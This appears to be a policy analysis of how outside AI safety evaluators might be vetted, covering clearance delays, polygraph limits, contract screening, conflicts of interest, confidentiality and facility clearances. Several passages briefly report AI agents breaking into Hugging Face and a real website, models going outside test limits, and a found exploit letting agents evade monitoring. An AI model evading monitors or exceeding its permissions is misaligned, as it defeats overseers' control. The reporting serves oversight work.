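| Security Check | Regular access to SECRET, supervised access to some TOP SECRET | The same, plus credit and financial history | 5 years |
| Developed Vetting | Regular access to TOP SECRET | The same, plus a full review of finances, a long personal interview and interviews with referees | 10 years |

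The residence periods exist because British officials can check a person's history in Britain far more easily than a history elsewhere. The periods are guidelines, and vetting staff can make exceptions, but they may be unable to complete the check on a candidate who falls short. This can exclude a British citizen who has spent six years at a Californian lab, while a foreign citizen who has lived in London for a decade can sometimes qualify.

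AISI prefers staff who can pass the Counter-Terrorist Check, which usually requires three years of living in the UK. Because most posts don't require the check, the institute can hire an American expert who arrived last month and restrict what she sees until she qualifies for more access. If it required Developed Vetting for everyone, it would mostly be choosing among people who had lived in Britain since about 2016.

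### How long it takes

The figures for contractors are the closest guide for an evaluator at a private organisation. DCSA's latest figures, which ClearanceJobs reported from a NISPPAC meeting, cover April to June 2026. An initial Top Secret clearance took an average of 243 days, of which 20 went to starting the case, 97 to the investigation and 126, more than half, to adjudication. A Secret clearance took 197 days.

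These averages include every case. DCSA used to report only the fastest 90%, so its older figures understate the average wait. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports that contractors waited 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the last quarter of 2025, under the old method. The rise to 243 and 197 therefore doesn't prove that the process got slower.

Clearance times have fallen across the government. The fastest 90% of cases in the highest tier, which includes Top Secret and the Energy Department's equivalent, took about 148 days in the first quarter of 2026, down from 206 a year earlier. The target is 75 days. GAO found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances grew from 2022 to 2025, so the improvement is recent and could easily reverse.

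None of these numbers is fully reliable. GAO checked 305 official clearance statistics from seven agencies for the spring of 2024 and found that 63% were inaccurate or incomplete. Many of the waiting times from 2020 to 2024 that agencies reported to Congress and the public were too low, largely because officials had used the wrong method of calculation. Officials say they have since corrected the method. But the Performance Accountability Council's own documents still give different figures for this spring's backlog. A chart in the main report shows 121,000 pending DCSA investigations, while the supplement shows more than 152,000. Both show a rise from about 100,000 in January.

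DCSA conducts far more investigations than AI oversight would plausibly require. It completed about 142,800 Top Secret and 426,400 Secret investigations in fiscal year 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026). Five hundred evaluators would add about a third of one percent to the Top Secret total, so the government could put them at the front of the queue without much effect on anyone else.

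The Council's quarterly figures cover speed, backlog and enrolment but not refusal rates. In older annual reports from the Director of National Intelligence, refusal rates at individual intelligence agencies were mostly below 10%. Even a current rate would understate how many people fail, because some withdraw when the questions become awkward, and a contractor's case normally ends without a decision if the employer stops sponsoring it.

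Recent British figures are scarce too. The National Audit Office, which audits government for Parliament, reported in 2023 that the vetting agency aimed to finish most Security Checks within 25 working days and most routine Developed Vetting within 95. The agency had repeatedly missed its Developed Vetting target.

### A four-month assessment

Suppose a lab invites six evaluators for four months (about 120 days), the size and length of Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI. Suppose also that the work requires Top Secret access, a requirement Apollo's published terms don't mention, and that the sponsor submits all six requests on the first day.

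| Basis for the estimate | Days until access | Days left for classified work | Share of the assessment lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' average, all cases | 243 | 0 | All of it, with clearance arriving 123 days after the end |
| Government-wide, fastest 90% | 148 | 0 | All of it, with clearance arriving 28 days after the end |
| Government's target | 75 | 45 | 63% |
| Preliminary determination, if it brings interim Top Secret access | 24 | 96 | 20% |

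Apollo announced its pilot on 16 November 2026. At the average processing time for contractors, clearances requested that day would arrive in mid-July 2027, four months after the team had left. To have everyone cleared by the first day, a sponsor would have had to apply around 18 March 2026. Nobody could have known to apply then, because it was almost four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and half a year before the company promised evaluators employee-like access.

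The table makes the process look slightly faster than it is, because it treats the team as one person. If each evaluator independently has an 80% chance of an early start, the chance that all six get one is only 26%. On average one of them, and quite often two, would have to wait for the full investigation. The evaluator who waits is likely to be the one with relatives abroad, whatever her role on the team. The 80% figure also covers every kind of federal job, so the rate for interim Top Secret access may well be lower.

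Britain's targets give a similar result. Developed Vetting has a target of 95 working days, or about 19 weeks, which is longer than the assessment. A Security Check, at 25 working days, would take five weeks and leave most of the assessment period.

Governments can grant access faster when they choose to. In January 2025 President Trump authorised interim access to Top Secret and compartmented information for incoming White House staff for up to six months, which would cover this whole assessment. The article in Homeland Security Newswire also gives an example of such an arrangement going wrong, citing press reports that one of Trump's aides worked in the White House for more than a year and repeatedly declined to start the normal process. Interim access for evaluators would need a fixed end date, with the full investigation under way from the beginning.

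The surer remedy is to clear evaluators before they are needed. A standing group of cleared evaluators could move between assessments in days, at least within one department. But they would need a sponsor before they had any classified task, and the rules tie eligibility to an actual need for access.

### What the check detects

A long wait might be worth it if vetting reliably kept out people who would betray a secret. Most of what researchers know about this comes from studying people who betrayed secrets.

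The longest data series on American spies comes from PERSEREC, the Pentagon's personnel security research centre. Katherine Herbig and Martin Wiskoff used court records, press reports and other open sources to study 150 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2001. Nearly two-thirds had volunteered; foreign intelligence officers, friends or relatives recruited the others. Herbig later extended the series to 2015, bringing the total to 209 people. Many of them had passed vetting and held clearances.

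Project Slammer, an American intelligence programme of the 1980s, interviewed about 30 imprisoned spies. Its researchers concluded that people typically turned to espionage during a personal crisis, when it seemed to solve a problem at work or at home. If that is right, the crisis often hasn't happened yet when investigators vet someone before hiring.

Both studies include only spies who were caught, and neither has a comparison group of honest colleagues. If a quarter of spies had money trouble, that means little unless we know how many loyal employees did too. Agencies observe only the people they clear, so they can't measure how many betrayals their refusals prevented. That would require clearing a random sample of the candidates they would have refused and waiting to see who leaked, which nobody can do.

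The polygraph is the one part of vetting that scientists have tested in quantity. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, published in 2003 by a committee of the US National Academies, reviewed 57 studies. It summarised accuracy on an index where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in the few field studies. But nearly all of the studies concerned a specific event, such as a mock theft, and the people tested had no training in defeating the test. Screening questions are vaguer, such as whether someone has ever mishandled a secret, and the committee thought that screening was almost certainly less accurate.

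The committee illustrated this with a hypothetical 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a generous accuracy index of 0.90. If examiners set the threshold to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they set it to protect loyal employees, only 39 of them fail, but eight spies pass. The committee concluded that agencies should not rely on the polygraph for screening employees. Defenders of polygraph screening reply that the prospect of a test deters some people and prompts others to confess, and the committee accepted that this can happen. It didn't happen with Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 and passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991.

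The same arithmetic applies to any check on a large group with few hostile members. In this example, 1,000 people want to be cleared as AI overseers, and two of them work for a foreign intelligence service. Nobody knows the error rates of a full background investigation, so the table uses three pairs of rates. The first and last are roughly the committee's polygraph thresholds, and the middle one is an assumption. Fractions in the table are averages over many such groups.

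| How strict the check is | Hostile people caught, of 2 | Hostile people cleared | Honest people refused, of 998 | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 20%, wrongly refuses 0.4% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4 | 9% |
| Middling: catches 50%, wrongly refuses 5% | 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Strict: catches 80%, wrongly refuses 16% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 160 | 1% |

With the middling check, adjudicators turn away 51 people, including one of the two spies. The other gets a clearance. About one in 950 cleared people is hostile, compared with one in 500 applicants, and the chance that a team of six includes a spy falls from about 1.2% to about 0.6%. Halving the risk is worthwhile, but whoever designs the scheme still has to assume that a cleared evaluator might be hostile.

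Whether 50 refusals are acceptable depends on the size of the field. The Pentagon can replace 50 refused candidates from a very large pool. AI evaluation employs people at a few dozen organisations, and under the guidelines, refusals would fall most heavily on people with family abroad. Two hostile people in 1,000 may also be an overestimate. Herbig found 209 American spies in almost 70 years, while more than four million people now hold clearances, according to GAO testimony quoted in EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. Uncaught spies would raise the rate, and AI overseers might attract more attention than the average clerk. But if the true rate is lower, an even smaller share of refusals will be correct.

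Defenders of vetting have two good replies. First, some of the 50 "honest" people are careless, heavily in debt or prone to talking, and an agency might reasonably refuse them even though they have no hostile intent. Second, the table leaves out the spies who never apply because they expect to be caught. Nobody has a credible count of them, but a foreign service would surely find it easier to place someone in a scheme with no checks.

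Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, who caused two of the best-known leaks of recent years, were both cleared for Top Secret and compartmented material. Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, copied a vast number of its files and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. A federal review of his 2011 reinvestigation found it inadequate. According to press accounts, investigators had not followed up an earlier security violation and had learned little from anyone other than his mother and his girlfriend. The Justice Department later accused USIS, which had done the work, of submitting at least 665,000 unfinished investigations as if they were complete. USIS settled the case in 2015. A more thorough investigation might have found the violation, but it would have been much less likely to find the political convictions that Snowden gave as his reason for the leak, which many Americans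 shared and no guideline forbids.

Teixeira's record contained clearer warnings. His high school suspended him in 2018 after a classmate reported remarks about guns and violence, and police cited the episode when they refused him a firearms permit. He still received his clearance in 2021 as an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, and soon began posting classified material to friends on Discord, a chat service. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

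The Air Force's inspector general found that the larger failure came after he had his clearance. Supervisors had caught him taking notes on intelligence he had no need to read and had told him to stop, but he still had access to the files and carried on. People in his unit who knew about this did not report all of it. A credit check or a search of arrest records would not have revealed what he was doing.

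## Screening evaluators by contract

A lab can screen outside evaluators by contract, choosing its own checks and finishing them in weeks, without the sponsor or adjudicator that a security clearance requires. If it catches an evaluator reading files she doesn't need, it can close her account the same day. The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under such contracts.

Such an agreement has to deal with leaks of the lab's secrets and with conflicts of interest, which give an evaluator a reason to judge the lab too kindly or too harshly. The labs have concentrated on leaks. In October 2026, people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. Outside critics tend to worry more about conflicts of interest, since each lab chooses its evaluators and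 often pays them.

### Identity and background checks

OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) gives an unusually detailed view of how a lab screens outsiders and what it expects of outside staff who handle its confidential data. OpenAI wrote these terms for professional-services subcontractors, and nothing in them shows that safety evaluators sign the same ones.

The subcontractor does the screening and keeps the evidence for OpenAI to inspect. It verifies each person's identity to the strictest of three levels in a US federal standard, which requires a trained person to compare the candidate with their documents. It confirms their jobs and education, searches criminal records everywhere they have lived or worked in the past seven years, and checks their names against US sanctions and export-control lists. At least 15 days before the work starts, it sends OpenAI a staffing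 plan that names everyone who will have access, and OpenAI can ask for further checks on any of them.

OpenAI treats the identity check and the criminal-record check as separate controls, for good reason. Someone using a stolen identity will pass a criminal-record search if the victim has a clean record. US prosecutors have brought several cases over North Koreans who used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs at American companies.

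Other rules depend on where a person is. Subcontractors may not recruit from countries under comprehensive US sanctions, places the State Department tells Americans not to visit, or regions at war, so a security researcher living in Kyiv would be excluded regardless of her record.

These checks are much faster than a clearance but shallower. Nobody interviews the candidate's former colleagues or searches intelligence files, and the screening clauses set no date for repeating the checks. That is a weakness if, as Project Slammer suggested, betrayal usually follows a personal crisis. Even 15 days would be too long in an emergency like the Hugging Face break-in, so a lab that wants outside investigators quickly would have to screen some in advance.

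OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), which cover suppliers in general, are looser. They require background screening but don't specify how many years it must cover, and they let OpenAI run its own spot checks on a supplier's staff. Neither document's screening clauses address whether a person owns shares in a lab or is married to someone who works at one, though OpenAI's terms for Transluce do cover conflicts of interest.

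### Disclosing conflicts

OpenAI said in September that labs and assessors should disclose conflicts before testing begins. Anthropic wants evaluators who are competent and independent of the developer, which would exclude anyone who holds the developer's shares or takes its funding, according to *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, a report in the Italian trade publication Punto Informatico.

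Evaluators have also written their own rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out any work whose pay depends on the outcome. It also rules out grants and investments from the labs Apollo evaluates, though Apollo charges them a market rate for the evaluation. Anyone with a financial interest in a lab must stay out of that lab's evaluation. The norms cover financial ties well but don't address other ties, such as a partner or close friend at the lab, or the hope of a job there. They also don't mention background checks on Apollo's staff or cooling-off periods.

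METR relies mostly on donors. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage runs, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. But it accepts free use of models from six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

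Free use of a model matters less than a fee, but evaluators cannot work without access, and only the lab can grant it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their access comes at a cost. METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring labs from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report, though they stood by its findings. Disclosure forms would not remove this pressure, because it affects every evaluator who hopes to be invited back.

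The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which more than 200 researchers had signed by October, says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the lab they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This is stricter than requiring disclosure.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, seems to fail this test because it is part of Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Anthropic also funds the evaluation directly. Even if no one at Faculty owned Anthropic shares or had friends at Anthropic, the firm would still have a lot to lose by publishing a damning report. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports.

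Since 2002, American law has barred financial auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the letter's demand is close to that rule. This weakens one possible defence of Accenture, that companies also pay their own financial auditors. A better defence is that few organisations have enough skilled staff to work inside a lab for years, and the letter's rule would exclude some of the largest. A lab could meet this objection by using Faculty for routine testing and leaving the final judgement on risk to an evaluator with no other business at stake.

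Goodfire, one of the four assessors that OpenAI named in November, is a less obvious case. OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Refusing a sale is some evidence of independence, but a possible buyer still has influence over a firm, and asking each researcher about their shares in OpenAI would not reveal it.

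### Why a check for one risk misses the other

Suppose two people apply to join an embedded team at Anthropic. The first has a verified identity, a clean record and a 20-year history of discretion, but her husband holds $2 million of Anthropic shares. She would pass every check for leak risk. The second has no shares, no friends at any lab and no other clients, but a foreign intelligence officer is paying him. Conflict-of-interest checks would catch him only if he disclosed the payments.

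| Check | Effect on leaks | Effect on conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and criminal record | Stops impostors and some dishonest people | None |
| Disclosure of shares, funding and family ties | Small, though it may reveal a link to a rival | Shows who should stay off the team |
| Pay that doesn't depend on findings | None | Removes the crudest incentive, but the evaluator may still want the next contract |
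| Confidentiality terms | Let the lab sue | Can make matters worse if the lab uses them to block criticism |
| Lab devices, escorts and logs | Make copying files harder and easier to trace | None |
| Ban on working for two labs at once | Keeps an evaluator from carrying secrets straight to a second lab | Can leave the evaluator dependent on one lab |
| Cooling-off period before joining a rival | Gives secrets time to go stale | None, if the evaluator wants a job at the lab under review |

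Neither set of checks covers a third risk, that honest evaluators with no conflicts of interest run a test badly. OpenAI (2026) described two cases last August. In one, Irregular, a security-testing firm, set OpenAI's models to attack a fictional target in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It was connected by mistake, the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real website.

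In the other case, the UK AI Security Institute had intentionally given models internet access without telling them which uses were allowed. It identified 19 events in which models went outside the limits of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The institute contained the activity about an hour after detecting it. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on isolation, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. A contract should therefore set rules for the test environment too, especially when a lab switches off a model's safeguards for the evaluator.

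### Confidentiality terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with evaluators who test models before release. The confidential information in these agreements includes what an evaluator learns about OpenAI, the evaluator's work product, and the terms of the agreement. The evaluator may publish research for non-commercial purposes, but only with OpenAI's prior written approval. In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which the evaluator must protect for as long as they remain secret.

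OpenAI says it reviews publications to check confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on results. Those are reasonable aims, but an approval right also lets a company delay or soften criticism, and readers can't tell when that has happened if the contract is secret. Secret contracts also make it hard for outsiders to learn how a lab screens evaluators. OpenAI's post covers pay and publication in some detail but has nothing on background checks, personal conflicts or cooling-off periods.

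Later agreements have given evaluators more freedom, though unevenly.

| Arrangement | Who works inside | Control over publication | May evaluators disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | One researcher from each | Public summary only, which OpenAI could redact | No |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six staff | No veto for Anthropic, which can require narrowly defined redactions | Yes, and they may dispute them in public |
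| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six staff for four months | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, according to Reuters. Those in the first carry out narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio started there, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR is in the third tier, with access like an employee's. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms while they built a working relationship.

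Such tiers make sense as protection against leaks, because a firm can show that it keeps secrets before it receives more of them. They make less sense for conflicts of interest, because a new evaluator that wants promotion has a reason to please Anthropic while Anthropic can still block its reports. Publishing the promotion criteria would reduce this problem, particularly if they excluded the evaluator's conclusions.

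A confidentiality contract can't forbid every disclosure. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity from liability under trade-secret law to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This protects an evaluator who finds evidence of fraud, but it does much less for one who finds that a lab's safety monitoring is poor, since poor monitoring may not be illegal.

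### Devices, escorts and logs

The strictest published arrangement is the pilot that METR and Redwood ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. According to CNA, OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the company issued them devices that "never left the premises". The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff.

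The controls did not stop them from finding serious flaws. One was an exploit that agents could have used to evade monitoring for hundreds of actions. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

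A lab-issued laptop protects against attacks on the evaluator's own systems as well as against a dishonest evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and had later probed its public infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A successful attack could have done much more harm if METR staff had kept a lab's training code on METR's own machines.

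OpenAI's professional-services terms include several supporting controls. Staff must use managed devices that the subcontractor can wipe remotely. The subcontractor must log each privileged action under a named person, keep the logs for at least a year, and hand them over on request. Visitors need an escort wherever they might see confidential data. When someone leaves the project, the subcontractor has one business day to end their access.

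These controls also let the lab watch the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that debates about access have concentrated on the lab's security and neglected the evaluator's. Without privacy, it is hard to fully trust an evaluation's independence or its results. A lab that manages an evaluator's laptop may be able to see which incidents she is reading about and what her draft report contains. It could then prepare excuses, or quietly fix only the system she is about to examine. An escort also makes interviews less private, and an engineer may not criticise her manager in front of a colleague from the security team.

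OpenAI has solved a small part of this problem by offering some testers "zero-data retention", meaning that the company doesn't store what they ask its models or what the models reply. A contract could extend the idea to an evaluator's notes. The lab would log every file she opens or tries to copy, but she would write her notes and drafts on a separate machine that stays in the building and that the lab can't read. At the end, a security officer could check the notes for a short list of agreed secrets. The lab would have less protection, since it would learn less about what she had written, but it could still trace any copied file.

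### Cooling-off periods

None of these controls works on what an evaluator remembers, which is why Charnock and colleagues recommended cooling-off periods.

Under OpenAI's terms for professional services, nobody on the staffing plan may do similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI agrees in writing. This is weaker than a cooling-off period because the staffing clauses set no waiting period after the work ends. According to the Reuters report on the negotiations, labs and evaluators were also discussing in October whether to ban embedding one person at two labs at once and whether to have lab employees observe the teams.

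A ban on simultaneous work is reasonable for individuals, but it makes labs harder to compare. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and someone who had seen both could more easily notice if one lab's safeguards were much worse. If every evaluator sees only one lab, that comparison depends on conclusions that each team can share without revealing secrets. METR would also need two separate teams.

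A true cooling-off period is difficult to impose by contract in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. State law voids almost any contract that stops a person from practising a lawful profession. In the leading case, *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court struck down an audit firm's agreement that barred a departing tax manager from working for clients he had recently served. An evaluator who signed a similar promise could probably ignore it. English courts will enforce such a restriction if it is reasonable in length and scope, so a lab might be able to bind an evaluator in London but not one in San Francisco.

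There are at least three ways round this. An evaluation organisation could keep a departing employee on its payroll for a few months without giving her access to new secrets, which she might accept if the pay were good enough. The lab and the organisation could agree that the organisation won't assign her to a rival lab for six months, since Californian courts are more lenient about restrictions between businesses, though she could still resign and join the rival. Or a legislature could impose the waiting period by statute.

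Financial auditing offers a model for the last option. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an audit firm can't audit a company if someone who worked on that company's audit within the past year has become its chief executive or one of its top finance officers. The firm loses the client, but the individual is still free to take the job. The rule covers auditors who join the company they examined, whereas the labs fear evaluators who join a competitor.

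A cooling-off period for AI evaluators should cover jobs at the lab they evaluate as well as at its rivals. Labs pay far more than nonprofits, and an evaluator who hopes Anthropic will hire her next year has a reason to be gentle with it now. A period that covered only rivals would leave that incentive in place, and might even strengthen it slightly, because the lab she is evaluating would be the only one free to hire her at once. Evaluators should also have to disclose any job talks during the assessment.

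### The cost of repeating every check

Each lab sets its own terms, so an evaluator who works with several labs may have to go through several screenings. If an organisation sends the same ten people to five labs over two years, and each lab insists on its own check, the labs will run 50 background checks. Shared accreditation could spare labs most of this repetition, much as nuclear plants accept one another's checks.

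Checks on the organisation would cost more than checks on people. The professional-services terms require a subcontractor to assess its risks every year, hire outsiders to attack its systems, obtain periodic independent assessments of its security programme, and report any security incident to OpenAI within 24 hours. It must also pay reasonable remediation costs after an incident, up to any limit in its contract. Accenture already has departments for this. Apollo, one of the better-established evaluators, was still working towards formal security certification in November 2025. METR, with $71 million in commitments, can probably afford the work, but a university group with four researchers could not.

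Applying terms like these to evaluators would favour large commercial firms, which are also the most likely to have other business with a lab. Strict protection against leaks could therefore make conflicts of interest worse. Labs could avoid this by having small evaluators work entirely on lab equipment, as METR and Redwood did in the summer pilot, because an organisation that never holds a lab's data on its own systems has much less to certify. The lab would then pay most of the cost, which seems fair because the secrets being protected are its own.

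### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators learn much of what they know from a lab's employees, who also have confidentiality duties. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. *The Wall Street Journal*'s sources said this included sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. On 9 October OpenAI added that a thorough investigation had found a significant breach of trust going beyond what the researchers had described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising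 safety concerns and said it would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. The statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not specify the breach. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In a letter to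 OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported.

Outsiders can't settle this. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets concerned or violating the privacy of its former staff, but a company with a weak case would also have reason to withhold details. The researchers may also have broken a written policy while doing what they reasonably understood to be their jobs.

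The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, regardless of who is right. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026), a repost of a CNBC article, quotes Balesni as writing that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. His account is second-hand, and he is in dispute with the company. But the fear is easy to believe, because employees had just seen the main contact for an outside investigation lose his job, with no public explanation of what he had done wrong.

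*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the letter's request that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". It also quotes a staff memo in which a research leader wrote that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

The terms for Apollo that followed in November do set limits, and tight ones, on its contact with employees and what it can publish from them. Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and it may suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information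 or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The company also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

These rules are an improvement because they would have made Korbak's position clear. They would be much less help to an engineer who wants to warn Apollo about something her managers would rather hide, because the company would learn of her approach before she could explain it. The limit on publication already protects OpenAI's secrets from careless use of interviews, so the limit on conversation adds less security than it seems. METR proposed in October that labs allow private interviews with staff. A lab could agree to that, keep its check on what evaluators publish, and promise in writing not to punish an employee for anything she tells a screened evaluator in good faith.

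## Clearing an organisation

A lab can give an outside evaluator access to its own secrets by contract, but only a government can give her access to government secrets, and it has to approve her employer as well as her. If an evaluation nonprofit hires a former intelligence analyst whose Top Secret clearance is still valid, she can't use it in her new job until the nonprofit has a facility clearance. This is a government's decision that an organisation may do classified work. Despite its name, it covers the organisation and not just a building.

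The American rules are in a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117. Its section *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR) bars a contractor and its employees from seeing classified information until officials have cleared the contractor. This makes sense because an employer decides what its staff work on, which computers they use and who reads their reports. Even a trustworthy analyst could lose secrets through an employer that a foreign government controls.

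The nonprofit also cannot avoid the rule by paying a cleared subcontractor to mark a model's answers to classified questions. The main contractor needs a clearance at least as high as the subcontractor's, even if only the subcontractor sees classified information.

### From sponsor to inspection

An organisation, like a person, needs a sponsor, which must show that the organisation needs classified information to do or bid for a particular job. DCSA, the agency that also investigates contractors' staff, then makes the decision for most contractors. The Energy Department has its own process for nuclear weapon information.

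Many applications fail at this stage. A 2023 law-firm notice, Mondaq's *DCSA Updates Facility Security Clearance Package Submission Procedures*, reported that DCSA was rejecting more than half of sponsorship requests and 70% of the document packages that followed. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post on a job site for cleared workers, gives the lack of an obvious need for classified access as one of the five main reasons for rejecting a sponsor's request.

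Some agencies don't want to sponsor anyone, or don't know how, according to the *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. The report claims to reflect the experience of 6,734 companies, but its researchers collected data from 105 organisations, including trade councils and security firms that represented the rest. The contractors are also describing their own regulator, so their complaints are better evidence of where the process is slow than of whether it is too strict.

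If DCSA accepts the sponsor's request, the nonprofit has to show that it exists under US law, is located in the United States or its territories, and has a record of lawful conduct. It must also name three officials, whose duties are in the eCFR's *Procedures*:

- a senior manager, who answers for the whole operation and cannot delegate that responsibility
- a security officer, who runs the daily protection of secrets
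- an insider-threat official, who watches for staff who might leak

One person can hold more than one of these three posts, which helps a small organisation. Each holder needs a personal clearance at the same level as the organisation's. DCSA can require the same of anyone else with power over the organisation, such as the chair of the board, or it can let the board pass a resolution that excludes that person from classified information.

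Permission to store classified material is a separate decision. If the evaluator's staff read classified material only at an agency's offices, they follow the agency's security procedures and the evaluator needs no approved storage. This is much simpler for an organisation with one or two classified projects. An evaluator that wants to run classified tests on its own computers must also appoint a security manager for that system.

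A cleared nonprofit must inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify the result to the government. Officials also do their own reviews, sometimes unannounced, and may examine every area and container under the nonprofit's control. That could worry a lab whose confidential documents are in the same office. The nonprofit could reassure the lab by keeping classified work and lab work on separate premises.

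DCSA may also end the clearance when the organisation no longer needs access. According to MITRE, a government training guide puts the limit at 12 months without classified work or bids, but MITRE's interviewees said the time allowed depended on the official handling the case. MITRE recommends allowing five years. That would suit AI evaluators, who might be needed urgently after an incident and then not again for two years.

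The regulation forbids contractors to use a facility clearance in advertising, so nobody should expect one to work as a public badge of trust. An evaluator's silence about clearance is therefore no evidence of whether it has one.

### How long it takes and what it costs

DCSA declines to give a typical time for clearing an organisation, and according to *Getting a Facility Clearance* no official document gives an average. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide, estimates three to six months, plus six months to a year if the organisation has foreign ties that need a remedy. Three to six months looks optimistic for an organisation whose managers have never held clearances, since the average wait for an initial Secret clearance is more than six months. DCSA can grant an organisation interim eligibility while it finishes investigating the managers, but is not required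 to.

The agency has promised to become much faster. In its June plan, DCSA (2026) aims to finish 90% of its reviews of organisations and their foreign ties within 14 days of receiving the documents, and to put any remedies in place within an average of 45 days. Meeting these targets depends on a new computer system that the agency plans to have fully working by the end of September 2027.

The government doesn't charge a fee for the clearance, but the organisation must pay for its security officer, its lawyers and any secure room. These costs are largely fixed, so they use up a larger share of a small group's income. If a security officer costs $180,000 a year and legal work costs $100,000 once (both figures are assumptions), the first-year cost is 2.3% of income for an evaluator with an income of $12 million and 28% for one with an income of $1 million.

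### The form on foreign ties

Officials also have to decide whether the organisation is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* defines this as a foreign interest having power over an organisation's management or operations that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. Under Part 117, this power can count even if nobody has used it yet.

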